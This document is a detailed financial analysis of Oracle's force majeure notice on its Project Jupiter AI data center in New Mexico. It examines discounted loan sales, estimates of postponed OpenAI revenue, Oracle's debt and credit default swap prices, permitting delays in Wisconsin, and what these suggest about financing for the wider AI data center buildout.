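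The 5 cents or so is still surprising if Oracle must cover the debt costs and cannot leave the lease, because a late permit should then cost the banks almost nothing in interest. Buyers may be worried about refinancing, or may doubt that the lease works as Reuters' source described. They may also expect Oracle to dispute more of its payments if the delay continues. Lenders who have signed confidentiality agreements can normally read the lease, so their doubts are more informative than shareholders' doubts.

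The September discount is harder to split among its causes, because nobody published a price for the Texas and Wisconsin loans at the same time. Local trouble certainly contributed, since the pipeline's route had been refused and the permit case was on hold until September 17. Some lenders may also have known about Oracle's notice before the press did.

Doubts about Oracle also grew over the summer, and S&P cut its credit rating in July to one level above junk. But banks were already offering discounts on the Texas and Wisconsin debt by May, before the downgrade and the notice. That timing points to the third cause. The three projects raised their $56 billion from dozens of banks within a few months, and although each has its own borrower, all the debt depends on rent from Oracle. A bank can consider Oracle sound and still refuse to lend more against its leases.

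The strain goes beyond Oracle. Colliander's *Bankernas AI-larm* (2026) reported that in August 2026, banks led by Morgan Stanley were planning to move off their books $15 billion of debt on a Texas site leased to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), Morgan Stanley's strategists had estimated that large cloud companies would spend about $3 trillion on data centers through 2028 and could pay for only about half of it from their own cash flow. Much of the rest has to come from lenders. US technology companies issued $157 billion of public bonds in the first nine months of 2025, up 70 percent from a year earlier, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

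Banks that cannot sell a loan can pay someone else to take the risk of default. For instance, they can buy credit default swaps on Oracle, because an Oracle default is the most likely way for the campus loans to fail. These purchases raise the price of the swaps. Some of the rise in that price may therefore come from banks hedging loans they could not sell, which makes it a less reliable sign that investors expect Oracle to default.

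星島日報 reports that people familiar with the November sales described them as ordinary management of the banks' loan portfolios. Sellers have a reason to say this, but the prices above 90 for the other Oracle sites give it some support. The sales had also been under way for months before the elections. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had begun reviewing banks' exposure to data centers, which gave European lenders like ING and Société Générale another reason to sell before the end of the year.

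### The Michigan dispute

Doubts about Blue Owl's willingness to back Oracle's sites arose nine months before the notice, when the Financial Times reported on December 17, 2025, that the firm would not fund a planned Oracle data center in Michigan, another Stargate site. Oracle disputed the implication, saying in Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) that final talks on the equity were on schedule and that its development partner, Related Digital, had picked the best equity partner from several options, "which in this instance was not Blue Owl."

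In Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears*, a person familiar with the matter gave a different reason, saying that Blue Owl was worried about possible delays and disliked the terms of the lease and the debt. Both accounts can be true, because an investor that asks for better terms than its rivals will often lose the deal. Oracle did not deny that Blue Owl had been interested, and Related Digital's choice of another firm does not show why Blue Owl was unavailable or unattractive. Oracle's shares fell 5.4 percent that day.

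The financing went ahead, as Oracle had said it would. According to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*, Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone supplied about $2 billion of equity, and roughly $14 billion came from bonds, about $10 billion of them bought by the bond manager Pimco. The bonds pay 7.5 percent and last 19.5 years. The borrower pays only interest for the first six years and then repays the principal over 13 years.

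This arrangement avoids two of the problems at Project Jupiter. A single large investor took most of the debt at the start, so banks did not have to spend a year looking for buyers. The bonds also last about as long as a typical Oracle lease, so a late opening would not force the borrower to find $14 billion quickly.

The cost is a higher interest rate, at least compared with what Project Jupiter's banks agreed to in 2025. Buyers of the New Mexico loans now want more than that. On the assumptions above, a buyer paying 90 cents on the dollar would earn about 10 percent a year over three years or 8.5 percent over five. At 85 cents, the return would be about 12 percent over three years or 10 percent over five. If Project Jupiter's owner had to refinance at such rates, Oracle would probably have to pay the extra interest.

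## What a delay does to Oracle's revenue and cash

If all of Project Jupiter opened six months late, Oracle might have to wait for about $16 billion of revenue from OpenAI. It would save only about $30 million in rent in the meantime, based on the earlier example. Oracle would keep the contract and could reduce the effect on its cash by buying chips later. But it already spends more cash than it brings in, and investors now demand much higher yields on its debt than they did in early 2026.

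### How the lease turns into revenue

Oracle earns nothing from the lease itself. OpenAI can start using and paying for the computing capacity only once Oracle has installed the chips and they have power. Oracle then records revenue as it supplies the service.

Oracle adds a signed contract to its backlog long before it records the revenue. Suppose a customer orders $10 billion of computing over five years. The backlog rises by $10 billion at once, and Oracle records $2 billion of revenue each year once the service starts. If the site is six months late, the $10 billion stays in the backlog for another six months, so an investor who looked only at the backlog would not notice the delay.

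Most of the backlog is due years from now. Oracle expects to turn about 13 percent of it into revenue in the 12 months after August 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). That is about $86 billion. Project Jupiter is due to open in 2028, so a delay there should not affect Oracle's forecast of at least $90 billion of revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in May 2027. It would affect revenue in fiscal 2028 at the earliest, and more probably in fiscal 2029.

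### Oracle's latest results

On September 10, two weeks before news of the notice, Oracle (2026) reported results for the quarter ended August 31. These were still its latest results on December 5 because its next quarter had ended only on November 30.

| | Year to May 31, 2026 | Quarter to August 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $67.4 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $18.1 billion | $7.4 billion |
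| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the period | $638 billion | $664 billion |

Oracle's free cash flow in the latest quarter was only slightly better than the fiscal 2026 average of about minus $5.9 billion a quarter. About half of the latest quarter's cash from operations came from customers paying far in advance. EconoTimes puts these prepayments at $11.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion.

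Accounting rules treat such early payments partly as loans from the customer, and Oracle records interest expense on them. They are new to Oracle, which had $4.6 billion of them in fiscal 2026 and none in the two years before, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* by the investment newsletter capefearadvisors. Oracle told investors to expect $20 billion to $25 billion of customer prepayments in fiscal 2027. If that forecast covers the same kind of payment, Oracle collected about half of the year's total in the first three months, and prepayments will add less cash in the remaining quarters.

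Some customers also supply their own chips. In June, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. Most of the backlog it added in roughly the first five months of 2026 came from contracts of this kind. OpenAI's big contract is older, and the county bond papers suggest that Oracle itself has to pay for most of the chips at Project Jupiter.

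Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 from debt and shares. It has already sold $20 billion of shares and said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. That leaves about $20 billion to raise, much of it presumably by borrowing between January and May 2027. The state may still be considering the air permit for Project Jupiter's power plant during those months.

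### Debt, future rent and the credit rating

Oracle had $125.3 billion of notes and other borrowings on August 31. The cost of new borrowing is a more immediate problem for Oracle than repaying this debt, most of which is not due soon. At the end of May, $90.3 billion of the principal was due after fiscal 2031, according to capefearadvisors.

Oracle had also committed to pay $288 billion on leases that had not yet begun, nearly all of them for data centers. Accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until it starts, so the debt figure excludes this sum, which is more than twice as large. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, noted that these commitments were almost $150 billion higher in December 2025 than one quarter earlier.

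Oracle's leases generally run 15 to 19 years, so $288 billion in rent, spread evenly, would come to $15 billion to $19 billion a year. Oracle's operations produced $32 billion of cash in fiscal 2026. Oracle can therefore afford this rent only if the new data centers bring in a lot of new revenue or it cuts its capital spending.

Oracle may also have to keep paying rent after its customers leave. Oracle warns in its annual report that its lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts." If a customer left five years into a 15-year lease, Oracle would need another customer to cover the rent for the remaining ten years, and the building would probably need newer chips.

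In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Another cut would make Oracle's debt junk. Many funds and insurers limit how much junk debt they hold, so some would have to sell Oracle's debt or stop buying it. Oracle has made keeping an investment-grade rating a financing priority. That gives it a reason to conserve even fairly small amounts of cash, although the rent relief is too small to affect the rating.

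### The cost of insuring Oracle's debt

Credit default swaps insure debt against default, and traders quote their yearly price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point of the insured debt. Five-year swaps on Oracle's debt cost 295 basis points on October 19, according to EconoTimes, which cited CNBC. By the start of December the price had reached 371 basis points, nearly twice its level in the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

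On December 4 the price rose again, to a record 384.87, which puts the cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt at about $385,000 a year. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 also reached 8.47 percent that day.

The price of the insurance gives a rough estimate of the risk of default. If bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, a common assumption, the yearly chance of default would be:

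3.85% ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 6.4%

Over five years, this adds up to a chance of about 27 percent. Investors' actual estimate is surely lower, because insurance sellers want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for expected losses. Banks hedging data center loans they could not sell may also have pushed the price up.

The bond yield is easier to convert into dollars. In February 2026, Oracle sold 40-year bonds that pay 6.85 percent, already 0.75 percentage points more than it had paid on 40-year bonds five months earlier. Borrowing $20 billion at 8.47 percent instead would cost an extra $324 million a year. If the force majeure notice caused even a tenth of that increase, the extra interest would exceed the $30 million of rent relief within a year. But there is no good way to measure the notice's share, and most of the increase probably has other causes.

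### The OpenAI contract

Press reports put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion, usually over about five years. Oracle has never confirmed this figure in its filings, and the newsletter capefearadvisors could not find any backlog in them assigned to a named customer. It still considered it reasonable to link the backlog to OpenAI, because the two companies have announced data center projects together.

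In a June 30, 2025 filing, Oracle disclosed a contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028. It did not name the customer, which is probably OpenAI. At $30 billion a year, $300 billion would take ten years to pay. Paying it over five years would require an average of $60 billion a year, so payments would have to rise well above the filed figure.

OpenAI matters to Oracle mostly as a source of future revenue. No customer supplied 10 percent or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7 billion of it. But $300 billion from OpenAI would be about 45 percent of Oracle's current backlog.

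### How much revenue a six-month delay could postpone

Oracle's commitment to OpenAI covers up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate capacity, of which Project Jupiter is one part. A high estimate of the postponed revenue follows from four assumptions:

- OpenAI pays $300 billion for the use of 4.5 gigawatts over five full years.
- Every gigawatt earns the same amount.
- Project Jupiter sells all 2.45 gigawatts of its power plant's capacity as computing.
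- The whole campus opens six months late, and OpenAI pays nothing for it until then.

Revenue per gigawatt-year = $300 billion ÷ (4.5 × 5) = $13.3 billion

Postponed revenue = $13.3 billion × 2.45 × 0.5 = $16.3 billion

The revenue is more than 500 times the $30 million of relief on Blue Owl's equity return. The full rent may also include loan repayments, in which case the notice could postpone another $600 million. Even then, the revenue would be about 26 times the relief.

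The third assumption overstates the power for computing equipment, which Epoch AI projects at only 1.75 gigawatts. The length of the contract matters even more.

| Postponed revenue | Five-year contract | Ten-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 gigawatts | $16.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 1.75 gigawatts | $11.7 billion | $5.8 billion |

The $16.3 billion estimate would be too low if OpenAI's $300 billion covers a five-year period in which the sites open gradually, because OpenAI would then be buying fewer gigawatt-years at a higher price each. If an average of three quarters of the capacity ran over the five years, the estimate would rise to $21.8 billion.

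Oracle's recent growth suggests that $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt is high but not absurd. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose by $1.6 billion from one quarter to the next, or $6.4 billion at a yearly rate. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the latest quarter, almost triple the amount in the quarter before. If it delivered that capacity evenly within each quarter, the average amount in use rose by about 0.57 gigawatts, so each gigawatt brought in about $11 billion a year. This rough estimate ignores growth from other customers and cases where the customer brought its own chips.

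Project Jupiter will almost certainly open in stages. If every stage slips by six months, the total postponed revenue is the same, but the effect on Oracle is more gradual. The table below assumes that the 2.45 gigawatts open evenly over a year, at the five-year contract's price.

| Period after the planned first opening | Revenue on schedule | Revenue six months late | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
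| Months 1–6 | $4.1 billion | None | $4.1 billion |
| Months 7–12 | $12.3 billion | $4.1 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Months 13–18 | $16.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The shortfall would be smaller if only some stages were late. For example, if the first half of the campus opened on time and the second half opened six months late, Oracle would wait for about $8.2 billion instead of $16.3 billion.

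### Postponed revenue and lost profit

If OpenAI still used the campus for its full term, Oracle would eventually get all of this revenue. At the 10 percent discount rate used for the rent example, receiving five years of payments six months late would reduce their present value by about $6 billion. If the contract had a fixed end date, Oracle might lose the $16.3 billion permanently. OpenAI could also be entitled to credits, or to cancel part of its order, if capacity came late. Neither company has published those terms.

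Revenue is also much larger than profit. Oracle does not report what it costs to run its AI data centers. The profit margin on its cloud and software business as a whole fell from 63 percent to 59 percent in fiscal 2026, but that business includes older, very profitable software products. If Project Jupiter had a margin of 30 percent, which is only an assumption, $16.3 billion of revenue would produce about $4.9 billion of profit. That is still more than 150 times the rent relief on the equity return.

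The effect on cash depends mainly on when Oracle buys the chips. If it postpones the purchases, its free cash flow could improve for a while. If the chips are already in the buildings, Oracle has to pay for them with no income from the site. Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's capital cost exceeds the $21 billion that Blue Owl and the banks have committed by about $45 billion, presumably mostly for equipment. Six months of interest on $45 billion at 8.47 percent would be $1.9 billion.

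Oracle's management expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028), 中财网 reported. Much of Project Jupiter would open after that period even on Epoch AI's schedule, so the forecast probably does not depend on revenue from the campus. Delaying the chip purchases could make the forecast easier to meet, while pushing both the spending and the income into later years.

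### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI expects to need large amounts of outside money. In an internal presentation from July 2026, which the Financial Times obtained, the company forecast total free cash flow of minus $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, even as annual revenue grew from $36 billion to $350 billion.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 77 percent a year to get there. At that steady rate, it would reach about $112 billion in 2028. Payments of $60 billion a year to Oracle would take more than half of that, before OpenAI paid its other computing suppliers or its staff. Payments of $30 billion would take a little over a quarter. In either case, Oracle's income from the contract depends partly on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

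The price of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record on December 4, amid reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. The shortfall was presumably a projection, since the quarter had almost four weeks left. One weak quarter does not mean OpenAI will fail to pay Oracle. But if its revenue were 20 percent below forecast every year through 2030 and it cut no costs, it would need about $150 billion more than the $278 billion it already expects to use up.

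A late campus would help OpenAI's cash position a little, because its payments would start later. The $16.3 billion in the high estimate is about 6 percent of the cash OpenAI expects to burn. OpenAI would also have less computing power to sell or to train models with, so it might not welcome the delay. If it struggled to raise money, though, it would have less reason to press Oracle to open the campus on time.

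Oracle could try to sell the computing to someone else if OpenAI could not pay. Oracle reported in September that demand for its AI computing was growing faster than supply, and it signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in that quarter. Other customers could probably take some of the campus's capacity, but finding buyers for all of it at OpenAI's price would be much harder, especially since a crisis at OpenAI would probably make other AI companies more cautious.

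### Whether Oracle feels delays more than its rivals

Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, argued after news of the notice that delays hurt Oracle more than other large cloud companies. He told Barron's, in remarks that Wheatley quoted, that investors worried Oracle might have to wait longer to turn some of its backlog into revenue. He said similar problems might spread to other companies but called Oracle's cash position the "most tenuous" among its major rivals.

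The argument is that a delay hurts Oracle more than it would hurt a company with plenty of spare cash. Such a company can wait six months for a data center and lose some income, but Oracle has to raise money during the wait, and a delay can lead lenders to ask for better terms. Oracle's customer OpenAI also needs outside money, so bad news about OpenAI could raise Oracle's borrowing costs while a site is late.

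Oracle's growth is the best evidence that it could withstand a delay. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121 percent in a year. At the pace of its latest quarter, Oracle delivers capacity equal to that of Project Jupiter's entire power plant about every nine months. A delay at the campus would be a serious setback even for a company of Oracle's size, but other sites would keep adding revenue. Oracle also said its newest contracts would not increase the amount of money it has to raise.

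The $664 billion backlog is a weaker counterargument. It is good evidence that customers want computing from Oracle, but Oracle has to build the data centers before it can collect most of the money. A larger backlog can therefore increase Oracle's need for cash, unless customers pay for the chips, as they do in some of the newer contracts.

Oracle's statement that Project Jupiter remains on schedule is hard to judge without knowing the dates it promised OpenAI. The same question came up in December 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied this in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, saying that there had been no delays to sites "required to meet our contractual commitments" and that it had agreed the timetable with OpenAI. If the OpenAI contract allows a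 later opening, Oracle could miss the 2028 date at Project Jupiter without owing OpenAI anything, but it would still have to wait for the revenue.

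## What the notice says about AI data center investment

Oracle's notice is good evidence that a very large data center can struggle to get power on time. It is much weaker evidence about demand for AI computing, because neither Oracle nor Blue Owl has suggested that OpenAI no longer wants the campus. Commentators have still drawn conclusions about the whole industry, with some treating the notice as a legal formality and others as the beginning of a crash.

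### The claims behind the investment

The AI data center investment thesis is the belief that demand for AI computing will repay the money borrowed and spent to build data centers, on the planned schedule. It combines four claims:

- Demand: customers will want the computing when it is ready.
- Power: developers can get electricity to their sites on time.
- Lending: banks and bond investors will keep financing construction at rates the projects can afford.
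- Payment: the customers will have the money to pay for what they ordered.

Investors need all four to be true, and the four are closely linked. Late power delays the revenue that lenders are counting on, and expensive loans make it harder to offer computing at a price customers can pay. If the four were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 66 percent.

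The schedule matters even if every data center eventually opens and fills up. Goldman Sachs estimates that a large cloud company needs about $11.6 billion of AI revenue a year from each gigawatt to earn a 15 percent return on its 2026 and 2027 computing investments, Wallstreetcn reported. A simple model shows how fast a delay erodes such a return. Suppose a company spends all its money before the planned opening date, earns a steady income for five years once the site opens, and then has nothing left to sell. For each dollar spent, an income of R dollars a year and a delay of d years, the yearly return r solves this equation:

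R × (1 + r)^−d × [1 − (1 + r)^−5] ÷ ln(1 + r) = 1

With no delay, a 15 percent return requires R to be about 0.278, or 27.8 cents a year after running costs. Keeping that income fixed gives these results:

| Delay | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Six months | 12.1% |
| One year | 10.2% |
| Two years | 7.7% |

In the model, a delay of about 20 months pushes the return below 8.47 percent, the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds on December 4. The model overstates the harm from a delay if a company can order its chips later, as Oracle probably can in New Mexico. But opening late can still make a data center a poor investment, even if it has plenty of customers.

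### Share prices on September 24 and afterwards

Oracle's shares were down 3 to 4 percent for most of the day. *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (Duprey, 2026) reported a drop of roughly 4 percent before the market opened. Reuters still put the drop at around 4 percent in a 3:17 p.m. story carried by BNN Bloomberg. StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) reported a drop of 3.4 percent by 3:50 p.m., ten minutes before the close.

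Larger figures of 5.3 percent and as much as 8 percent also circulated. They may describe a low point during the morning, though this is a guess. They don't represent the whole day well, because the reports from before the opening and from late afternoon agree closely.

Shares in Oracle's partners fell too. Four minutes after the market opened, Blue Owl was down 3 percent and Bloom Energy 8.6 percent, according to 东方财富网's *Blue Owl Capital股价开盘下跌3% Bloom Energy股价重挫8.6%* (2026). Bloom had the most obvious reason to fall, since it cannot install its fuel cells until the state issues the air permit. Its shares had also risen 230 percent in a year, Duprey noted, so investors had already priced in many future orders. Blue Owl's shares had lost 46 percent over the same period.

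Some of the stock losses on September 24 were unrelated to the New Mexico project. *Stocks Struggle Against Inflation and Rate Risks* (Dittman, 2026) attributed the wider market's trouble that day to inflation, after a business survey showed that price pressures remained a major concern. Inflation can lead to higher interest rates, which are especially bad for companies that borrow heavily to build.

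The reaction was smaller than the 5.4 percent drop in December 2025, when investors learned that Blue Owl would not fund Oracle's Michigan site. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) observed that even a slight hint of data center trouble could scare investors. By September 2026 they had already heard a lot about Project Jupiter. The Financial Times had reported the discount on its loans, and Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had answered questions about the site on September 10. According to StockStory, Magouyrk told analysts that it would not hurt the company's forecasts, a fairly easy promise to make because the forecasts covered a year that ends before the campus opens.

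Oracle's shares were already down 55 percent from a year earlier, according to Duprey, and 30 percent since January, according to Peck.

Several later falls were larger than the one on September 24. *Oracle debt yields near 9 percent as shares slide* (Mark, 2026) reported on October 20 that the shares had dropped nearly 9 percent in a broad technology sell-off, which followed high inflation figures and a jump in corporate bond yields. The shares lost almost 7 percent more on November 5, after the midterm elections. News about interest rates and politics therefore moved Oracle's shares more than the notice did. A share price combines investors' views on all four claims, so none of these falls shows which claim investors had begun to doubt.

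### The notice as a routine precaution

Oracle is the main proponent of the view that the notice is ordinary contract management, and has called such notices commonplace in large developments. Peck similarly compared the notice to "an FYI to the developer". The best argument for this view is that sending a notice costs little, while missing the deadline to send one can forfeit a valid claim.

Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, were more worried. They wrote in a note quoted by Peck that the notice "signals the company's own risk assessment has shifted enough to warrant legal cover." This is compatible with Oracle's explanation, since a company can have a standard procedure that it follows only when it thinks a delay has become a serious possibility.

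Companies keep force majeure notices private, so nobody outside the industry can count how many other data center tenants have sent similar ones, and Oracle's description of them as "commonplace" is hard to check. The power supply for Oracle's Wisconsin campus is also running late, but news reports mention no force majeure notice there. The comparison is only partial, because Oracle may have sent one privately, or its Wisconsin lease may make someone else responsible for the power.

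The law firm Quinn Emanuel tells clients that force majeure in AI data center projects is "no longer a back-end boilerplate provision" and advises them to state in their contracts who bears the risk of power constraints and scarce equipment. If companies follow this advice, future leases will be more specific about what happens when power arrives late. That could make loans easier to price, but also harder to get for sites without an assured power supply.

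The notice is relevant to the power claim even if it was routine, because Oracle presumably knows more about its power schedule than any outside analyst, and it judged the risk of delay high enough to protect itself. Oracle has given no estimate of how likely a delay is or how long it would last.

### The notice as a local permitting failure

Andrew Keches, a credit strategist at the British bank Barclays, told clients after the notice that the New Mexico problem had no implications for other projects, according to Wallstreetcn. He has a strong case. The pipeline has been held up over 0.63 miles of state land, and the state's highest court halted the air permit hearing for 25 days. Few other data centers need a permit for a 2.45-gigawatt fuel-cell plant, and in November the loans for Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin sites were still selling for more than those for the New Mexico site.

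The Wisconsin campus, Project Lighthouse in Port Washington, is the best test because it has the same tenant and final customer but gets its power differently. It needs 1.3 gigawatts from the public grid. American Transmission Company must first build a high-voltage line to the site, which the state's Public Service Commission must approve.

Wisconsin's regulators accepted the company's application for a $1.4 billion data center power line as complete in December 2025. The company then filed or refiled 564 documents, some of them proposing new routes. *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (Tomich, 2026) reports that the commission voted on August 6, 2026, to revoke its acceptance. Landowners had organized against the line, but the commission said it objected to the number of changes. Its chair, Summer Strand, said that so many changes made it harder for the public to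 take part. The commission closed the case on September 10, and the company applied again eight days later.

Aterio, a data center research firm, worked out what this would do to the schedule:

| Aterio's scenario | Partial power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base case | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Delayed | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The delayed scenario looks the most realistic. The commission had until October 19 to decide whether the new application was complete. Aterio found that similar lines took 355 to 358 days from that point to get a decision, which would mean October 2027. The transmission company must give six months' notice before it starts work, and its original plan allowed about a year for construction, which would put completion in April 2029. *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen,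 2026) also gives 2029 for full power, with 310 megawatts possible in late 2027.

Oracle had promised to start delivering computing capacity from the site in the second half of 2027. Wallstreetcn used Goldman's revenue figure to estimate that nearly $900 million a month in income is being postponed in Wisconsin. This is close to $11.6 billion a year for the 902 megawatts that Aterio expects the computing equipment to use. The estimated cost of the line and related work has risen by about 75 percent, to between $2.48 billion and $2.72 billion.

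Wallstreetcn's argument that Wisconsin was proving Keches wrong is only partly fair. New Mexico's troubles did not cause Wisconsin's, which began before the notice became public, so Keches was right if the point was that one delay would not spread to another site. But if the point was that other projects faced little risk of the same kind, Wisconsin is a clear counterexample. Both sites are waiting for state approval, even though the New Mexico project tried to avoid the grid and the Wisconsin project relied on it.

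Aterio has now marked two of Oracle's five main campuses as at risk of delay. That is a high share, but five sites leased by one fast-growing company are a poor sample of the industry.

Data centers also run late for reasons other than permits. In December 2025, Jonathan Koomey, a longtime data center researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the labor and material shortages reported at some of Oracle's OpenAI sites were plausible because construction cannot move as fast as software development. Koomey also guessed, more than nine months before the notice became public, that Project Jupiter was one of the delayed sites.

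Local opposition may soon become a statewide problem in more places. The governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have each called for a moratorium on new data centers, according to *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026). They do not take office until January, and their campaign positions may not become law. A moratorium on new sites might even help the owners of existing ones by limiting competition. For companies that still need permits, though, it would make the power claim much harder to believe.

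These delays have local causes, but data center projects elsewhere also risk being late. An investor with loans in several states could have several late projects, each delayed by a different dispute.

### The notice as a weakness particular to Oracle

Jackson Ader of KeyBanc holds this view most clearly, calling Oracle's cash position more tenuous than those of its main rivals. Peck likewise described Oracle as the weakest of the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the largest cloud networks. If a richer company could have waited out a late permit without trying to postpone rent, the notice reflects Oracle's finances more than anything about AI.

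Evidence from Wisconsin supports this argument. Under the state's rules for very large electricity customers, companies with a credit rating below A− must post collateral, and Oracle's rating is BBB−, three steps lower. *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026) reported that Oracle might have to guarantee about $7 billion. Oracle estimates that the bank guarantees alone could cost more than $100 million a year, over three times the $30 million that a six-month postponement in New Mexico would save on Blue Owl's return.

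Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the two companies dropped plans to enlarge their campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta, the owner of Facebook and a stronger company than Oracle, then considered leasing the site, and the chipmaker Nvidia helped arrange the talks.

The Abilene case suggests that the industry as a whole still wanted more space, which supports the demand claim, but also that a single customer's needs could change within months. That is a risk for Oracle, which signs leases of 15 years or more and depends heavily on that customer, OpenAI. Oracle cannot assume that a company like Meta would want every site OpenAI no longer needed, especially one without power.

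Oracle's weak credit cannot fully explain the project's financing costs, because richer companies face some of the same costs. Lenders demanded a higher yield for Project Walleye, a Meta-backed data center with its own power plant, according to the Financial Times report that Wallstreetcn summarized in August. They had to judge the risks of both a power plant and a data center. Oracle would therefore probably have paid extra for the New Mexico design even with a much better credit rating.

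Oracle's finances explain why it cares so much about the timing of payments but have little to do with why the power is late. A company with plenty of cash would have needed the same air permit and strip of state land, though it could perhaps have chosen a site where power was easier to supply, or paid for a backup.

### The notice as an early sign of wider financing trouble

*Das Kreditereignis beginnt mit Oracle* (2026), a market commentary from Germany published on the day of the news, gave the most alarming interpretation. It called the notice the credit event that would end the AI bubble and blamed rising interest rates. In the market for default insurance, a credit event is something like a bankruptcy or a missed debt payment, and Oracle had experienced neither. The commentary's broader argument deserves more attention. AI companies have borrowed on the assumption that interest rates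 would stay low and sites would open on time, and both assumptions were in doubt by September.

Sean Johnstone, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, made a more careful version of the case the day after the news. According to Wallstreetcn, he warned that permits, redesigned power plans, community opposition and limited local infrastructure were threatening construction schedules and the assumptions behind the financing. *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) also treated the notice as a sign of risk to the wider buildout. Even without a crash, if lenders come to expect delays, they will charge more for every project, and some projects will no longer be worth building.

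The Texas data center leased to Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, is a useful test because Oracle has no part in it. Nexus Data Centers is building the campus in Hubbard. In August, banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of the project's debt as bonds, and possibly part of it as loans. Google is a strong backer, but according to the Financial Times, its support starts only when the buildings are finished. Until then, investors would bear the risk of delays and extra costs, and the banks expected the bonds to be rated junk.

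As in New Mexico, the plan is to power the site with its own gas-fired plant rather than wait for the Texas grid. But the two projects protect investors differently. In New Mexico, Oracle reportedly covers the cost of the debt from the start, which on paper is better for lenders than a guarantee that begins at completion.

Private lenders were still willing to join in the summer. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) reported on August 20 that the investment firm Eagle Point was lending about $1.3 billion as part of a $16 billion package for the Texas campus. But the banks have reportedly shelved the bond sale. The governor-elect's call to stop data center construction in Texas is a plausible reason, because buyers would own the debt of an unfinished campus, and if the state halted the work, Google's support might never begin. Higher interest rates could also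 have made the sale unattractive, so the delay doesn't clearly support either explanation. It is mainly relevant to the lending claim, and also to the power claim to the extent that state politics caused it.

Two other deals suggest that lenders are still available but have become more demanding:

- In October, banks were marketing $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw nervousness among lenders in its high interest rate and in a provision tied to credit ratings.
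- The same month, Anthropic was reportedly offering the investment firm Blackstone more than 10 percent a year to finance chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) took this from a social media post, so it is weak evidence. Anthropic's credit rating was BB+, one step below Oracle's.

A buyer who paid 90 cents on the dollar for Project Jupiter's loans would earn a yield of about 10 percent over three years. If the report about Anthropic is right, lenders wanted similar returns from a borrower with no connection to the dispute in New Mexico. This is some of the better evidence against blaming Oracle alone, although lenders normally charge more to finance chips, which lose value faster than buildings.

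Borrowing costs were also rising well outside AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) reported surging government bond yields at the end of September. The average 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.58 percent, its highest since November 2023, and Oura, a health technology firm, called off its stock market debut. Homebuyers and Oura have no connection to data center permits, so not all of the rise in interest rates reflects a judgment on AI, though a general rise can still hurt AI projects badly.

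Some people also see the discounted loan sales as evidence that the lenders are changing. The Financial Times report presented the Texas plan as part of a move from bank loans to bonds, because the bond market is larger and can supply long-term money faster. In this view, banks that sell their data center loans make room for new ones. The Michigan campus supports this view, since bond investors financed most of that project in 2026 while banks were still trying to sell the New Mexico loans. But the shelved Texas sale shows that this move has limits, since bond investors may not want construction risk any more than banks do.

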